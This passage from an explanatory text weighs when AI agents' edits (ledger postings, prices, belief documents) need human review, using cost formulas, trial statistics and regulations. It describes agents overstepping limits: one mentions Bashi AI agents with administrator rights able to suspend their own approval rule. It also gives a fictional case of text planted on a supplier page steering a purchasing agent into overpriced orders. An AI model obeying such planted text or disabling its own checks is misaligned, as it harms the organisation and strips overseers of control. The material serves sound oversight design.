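| | Wiki spelling fix | Ledger posting | Belief document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits (*p*) | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Loss per bad edit (*L*) | $5 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Saved by review, per edit | $0.05 | $100 | $20 |
| Cost of review and delay, per edit | $1 | $10 | $30 |
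| Catch rate at which review breaks even | None | 5% | 30% |

For the spelling fix, direct write wins easily. Even a reviewer who caught every bad fix would save only 10 cents per edit.

For the ledger, review is worth its cost even if the reviewer is poor. A reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the same as the testers in the Claude Code experiment, would still save $27.20 per posting at a cost of $10.

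For the belief document, review costs more than it saves unless the catch rate passes 30 per cent. Even when review isn't worthwhile, the agent should write directly to the document only if a good edit is worth more than about $105, because its unreviewed errors would cost an average of $100 per edit. Otherwise, the agent shouldn't edit the document. The team could have it gather evidence instead, or make proposals easier to check so that the catch rate rises.

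When a case is this close to the threshold, a small change can reverse the answer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the model, slight changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly change which option is best.

### Two more costs of approval

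A reviewer also rejects a fraction *f* of good edits. If each of these rejections costs *V*, this adds (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V* to the cost of review.

Approval can also make the remaining errors more harmful, because readers may check a claim less carefully if they know that someone has approved it. If this adds *D* to the loss from each error the reviewer misses, the full rule is

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *D*.

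Suppose the belief document's reviewer rejects 10 per cent of good edits, at a cost of $100 each, and approval adds $500 to the harm from each missed error. False rejections then cost an average of $9.50 per edit. Misplaced trust costs another $20, which is as much as the reviewer saved by catching errors. To break even, the reviewer must catch about 52 per cent of errors instead of 30 per cent. A label such as "checked against the January survey" may do less harm than "approved", because readers can see what the reviewer checked.

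### What changes the answer

The loss from a bad edit depends heavily on how long it stays live and who acts on it. A shop that sells four desks a day at €30 below the right price loses €120 if someone notices the error after a day and €840 if nobody notices for a week.

Other agents can act on a bad entry faster than people can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the fictional example of a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. Text planted on a supplier's web page leads it to ignore a rival supplier, and it places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. If every order is for the full 50,000 rupees, the company overpays by about 333,000 rupees. A weekly review would stop the agent after about ten orders.

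An attacker who can feed input to the agent can choose an edit that does great damage, make it look routine so that the reviewer is likely to miss it, and keep trying. An error rate measured on honest supplier documents is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone forges one.

Automated tests reduce the benefit of human review because fewer bad edits reach the reviewer. If tests first stopped 90 per cent of the bad ledger postings, *p* would fall from 1 to 0.1 per cent. A reviewer who still caught half of the rest would save $10 per posting, exactly what the review costs. The remaining errors would probably be harder to catch, so review might save less than it costs.

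*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why average rates can mislead when the same cases are difficult for both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose half of all ledger postings are easy and half are hard. The agent gets 0.1 per cent of the easy postings and 1.9 per cent of the hard ones wrong, and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of the errors in easy postings and 90 per cent of those in hard ones. The averages are a 1 per cent error rate and a 50 per cent miss rate, which together suggest that 0.5 per cent of postings will go live with an error. The true figure is 0.86 per cent, because most of the agent's errors are in the hard postings, where the reviewer misses the most. The reviewer therefore catches only 14 per cent of this agent's errors, so a test that plants errors to measure the catch rate should include the kinds of mistake the agent makes.

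A better review screen can help reviewers catch more errors with less effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

### Reviewing only some edits of a kind

The rule implies that a team should review either all edits of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a reason to review some of them, which is that an uncorrected error can cause further errors. Let *a* be the share of edits that go live without review, *h* the expected harm from one of them, and *β* a measure of how strongly errors compound. The average cost per edit is then

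*r* × (1 − *a*) + *h* × *a* × (1 + *β* × *a*).

If errors don't compound (*β* = 0), the best choice is again all or nothing. If they do, and *h* is less than *r*, the cost is lowest when

*a* = (*r* − *h*) / (2 × *β* × *h*),

or when *a* is 1, if the formula gives a larger number. For example, if *β* is 1.5 and the expected harm is 30 per cent of the cost of a review, the organisation should leave 78 per cent of edits unreviewed and check the rest. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it overstates the value of review. The book also acknowledges that nobody has measured *h* or *β* in a working system. Reviewing a sample has another benefit, though, because it shows whether the agent's error rate is changing.

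### Losses that are too large or uncertain to average

A team often can't estimate the loss from a bad edit precisely, but it may be able to judge whether the loss is large enough to justify review. With the invented figures, review is worthwhile when the loss exceeds $100 for the spelling fix, $2,000 for the ledger posting and $3,000 for the belief document. The belief document is a close call because its estimated loss of $2,000 could easily be wrong by half. For the ledger posting, direct write would be the better choice only if an error cost less than a tenth of the estimate.

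The average loss can also be low even when a single mistake could ruin the organisation. A one-in-100,000 chance of a mistaken $2 million payment adds only $20 to the expected loss per edit. A company with $500,000 in the bank should still prevent that payment, for example by having software block transfers above a fixed limit unless two people approve them.

Lonkar makes a similar point about overall accuracy scores. A system can score well on average while often getting the sign of an amount wrong, so Lonkar proposes a separate maximum error rate for each critical item. Good performance elsewhere can't make up for exceeding one of these limits.

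### When the law requires a second person

Some rules require independent approval even when the expected saving is small. The EU's *ICT change management* (2024) rules for financial firms require those who approve changes to software and systems to be independent of those who request and implement them. The rules belong to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is unrelated to the DORA research programme. Aquilina explains in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* that firms must also test material changes before deployment and be able to roll them back. The independence requirement refers to "functions", so it is unclear from the wording alone whether an AI reviewer could give the approval.

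US rules for drug manufacturing deal with automation more directly. At the end of each stage of production, a manufacturer must calculate how much usable product the batch has yielded. Under the FDA's *Calculation of yield* (2013), one person does the calculation and a second independently verifies it. According to the eCFR, the online collection of federal regulations, automated equipment can replace the person performing such a step, but one person must still check that the equipment performed it properly. The manufacturer must also keep a record of the program and evidence that it works. R&D World reports that the FDA declined a request to extend this arrangement to laboratory data.

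Who counts as a "person" was already a question in 1987, when the FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* addressed how a production record should identify the person who performed or checked a step when a computer had done it.

Data-protection law can also require human involvement. With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction could apply to an agent that marks a customer as ineligible for credit, but would not apply to one that corrects the spelling of the customer's street.

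Where the law requires approval, the organisation must pay for a review anyway, so it only needs to decide whether a more careful review is worth the extra cost. In the ledger example, suppose a quick review costs $10 and catches 13.6 per cent of bad postings, while a careful one costs $20 and catches half. Spending the extra $10 saves another $72.80 per posting.

### Three possible defaults

An organisation could start every agent with a propose-only permission and widen it as the agent earns trust. Nobody knows a new agent's error rate, and while it can only propose, a mistake that the reviewer catches leads only to a rejected draft. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a website that its author runs this way. The agent submits each output as a diff, software checks the diff's format, and the agent can't publish a page or write to the live database.

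The main weakness of this default is that the organisation may overestimate its control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve proposals as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy states. It recommends that firms support claims of human approval with evidence, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch planted errors.

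An alternative is to give agents direct write access, with software that blocks known kinds of error and an easy way to undo any others. Ghanem, writing about computer security, supports this for actions that people can undo and that software can check independently. The case is stronger when there is no time for a competent review, or when there are so many requests that reviewers would approve them without proper checks. Ghanem argues that in those situations, checking a sample of actions afterwards can catch more errors than asking someone to approve every one.

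Ghanem cites a 2025 competition in which AI systems, working without human help, found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of the flaws they found. This shows that unsupervised systems can do useful work where tests can judge the result. It is weaker evidence for letting agents edit a refund policy, which no test can check. Being able to revert edits easily also doesn't help with errors that nobody notices.

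A third approach sets permission by type of edit. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe software whose rules first block dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send everything else to a person. They base the rules on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. In their telephone network example, the agent fixes minor faults itself and passes serious ones to staff. In their lending, legal and hospital examples, the agent only makes recommendations.

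Practitioners already make similar distinctions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. 69.2 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1 per cent would never give it full administrator rights.

Sorting edits creates its own errors. Changing "now refundable" to "not refundable" alters one letter, so a rule that automatically accepts small spelling corrections could let it through. Very detailed rules might avoid such mistakes, but someone has to keep them up to date.

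Setting permissions by type of edit fits the decision rule best, because error rates, catch rates and losses all vary by type. The other two defaults then become starting points for particular types. Unfamiliar edits that could do serious harm should start as propose-only, while reversible edits that could do little harm can start with direct write and automated blocking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar division and adds that actions still need human review if they affect outsiders or if the system has low confidence in them.

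When reviewers can't check everything that deserves review, *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends focusing on the work where review improves quality most. Suppose a ledger review takes 5 minutes and a belief-document review takes 20. With the invented figures, the ledger review prevents $20 of loss per minute of review and the belief-document review prevents $1, so reviewers should check the ledger first.

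### Earning wider permission

An agent can earn direct write for one kind of edit by showing that its error rate is low enough for review to stop paying. From the rule, that happens when *p* falls below

(*r* + *w*) / (*c* × *L*).

Suppose a wrong product price costs a company $400 on average, review and delay cost $2 per edit, and reviewers catch half of the errors. Requiring review then saves money if more than 1 per cent of the agent's edits are wrong.

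To test the agent, someone compares a set of its proposed price changes with the original price lists. If all of the first 300 are correct, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would have only a 4.9 per cent chance of making 300 correct edits in a row. With *n* edits and no errors, the upper limit is

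1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to about 2.1 per cent.

An agent needs a much longer trial when its errors are more expensive. The ledger's threshold is 0.1 per cent, and by Lonkar's calculation the agent would need 2,995 correct postings in a row to show that its error rate was below that. Many companies would find it simpler to review the postings than to run such a long trial.

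The result applies only to edits like those in the trial. An agent that copies 300 prices correctly from one supplier's spreadsheet hasn't shown that it can read another supplier's scanned catalogue, or that it would resist planted instructions. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. Lonkar warns that 300 invoices based on one supplier's template provide less evidence than 300 unrelated ones, because the agent may get them all right for the same reason.

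If a reviewer notices only half of the errors in the 300 edits, finding none supports an error rate below about 2 per cent, not 1 per cent. Checking the edits properly takes 60 hours at 12 minutes each.

The company should also decide in advance how many edits to test and how many errors to allow. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent would complete 300 edits without a mistake only 22 per cent of the time, so a trial that allows no errors would reject most agents that are accurate enough to pass. Letting agents retake the trial until they pass would defeat its purpose, because even an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing such a trial at least once in ten attempts.

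Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested a more flexible arrangement in which an agent's stated confidence determines which of its answers a person reviews. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records. For each system, they used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a person would review an answer, then tested that threshold on the other half.

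GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to reach 76 per cent accuracy after review, people would have to check 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Confidence was less useful for some other systems, such as the Gemini models, which reported 100 per cent confidence in as many as 73 per cent of cases.

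No one reviewed the answers in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, so no target above 90 per cent could be reached. An organisation using this method would need to measure its own reviewers' accuracy. A target of 76 per cent would also be far too low for a ledger.

### Losing permission

A trial measures the agent as it was at the time. Chatrath and colleagues recommend repeating the trial after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. A company could enforce this by making the agent's credential for writing directly to the records expire whenever someone changes the model or its instructions.

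Permissions tend to widen. Wang and colleagues found that users who click "always allow" gradually expand what an agent may do, and that none of the 21 systems they examined had a principled way to both widen and narrow the limits. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired of being asked.

An agent with permission to write directly therefore needs regular checks and a clear condition for losing that permission. For example, a company could check 100 random price changes a month and return the agent to propose-only if two or more are wrong. If the agent's error rate had risen to 5 per cent, this test would catch the problem about 96 per cent of the time. If the rate was still 0.5 per cent, the agent would lose its permission by chance in about 9 per cent of months, and the company would pay for some unnecessary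 review.

One serious error may justify stopping the agent without waiting for the monthly sample. Ghanem would let only people change an agent's limits. At Bashi AI, agents had administrator rights, so they could suspend the approval rule themselves.
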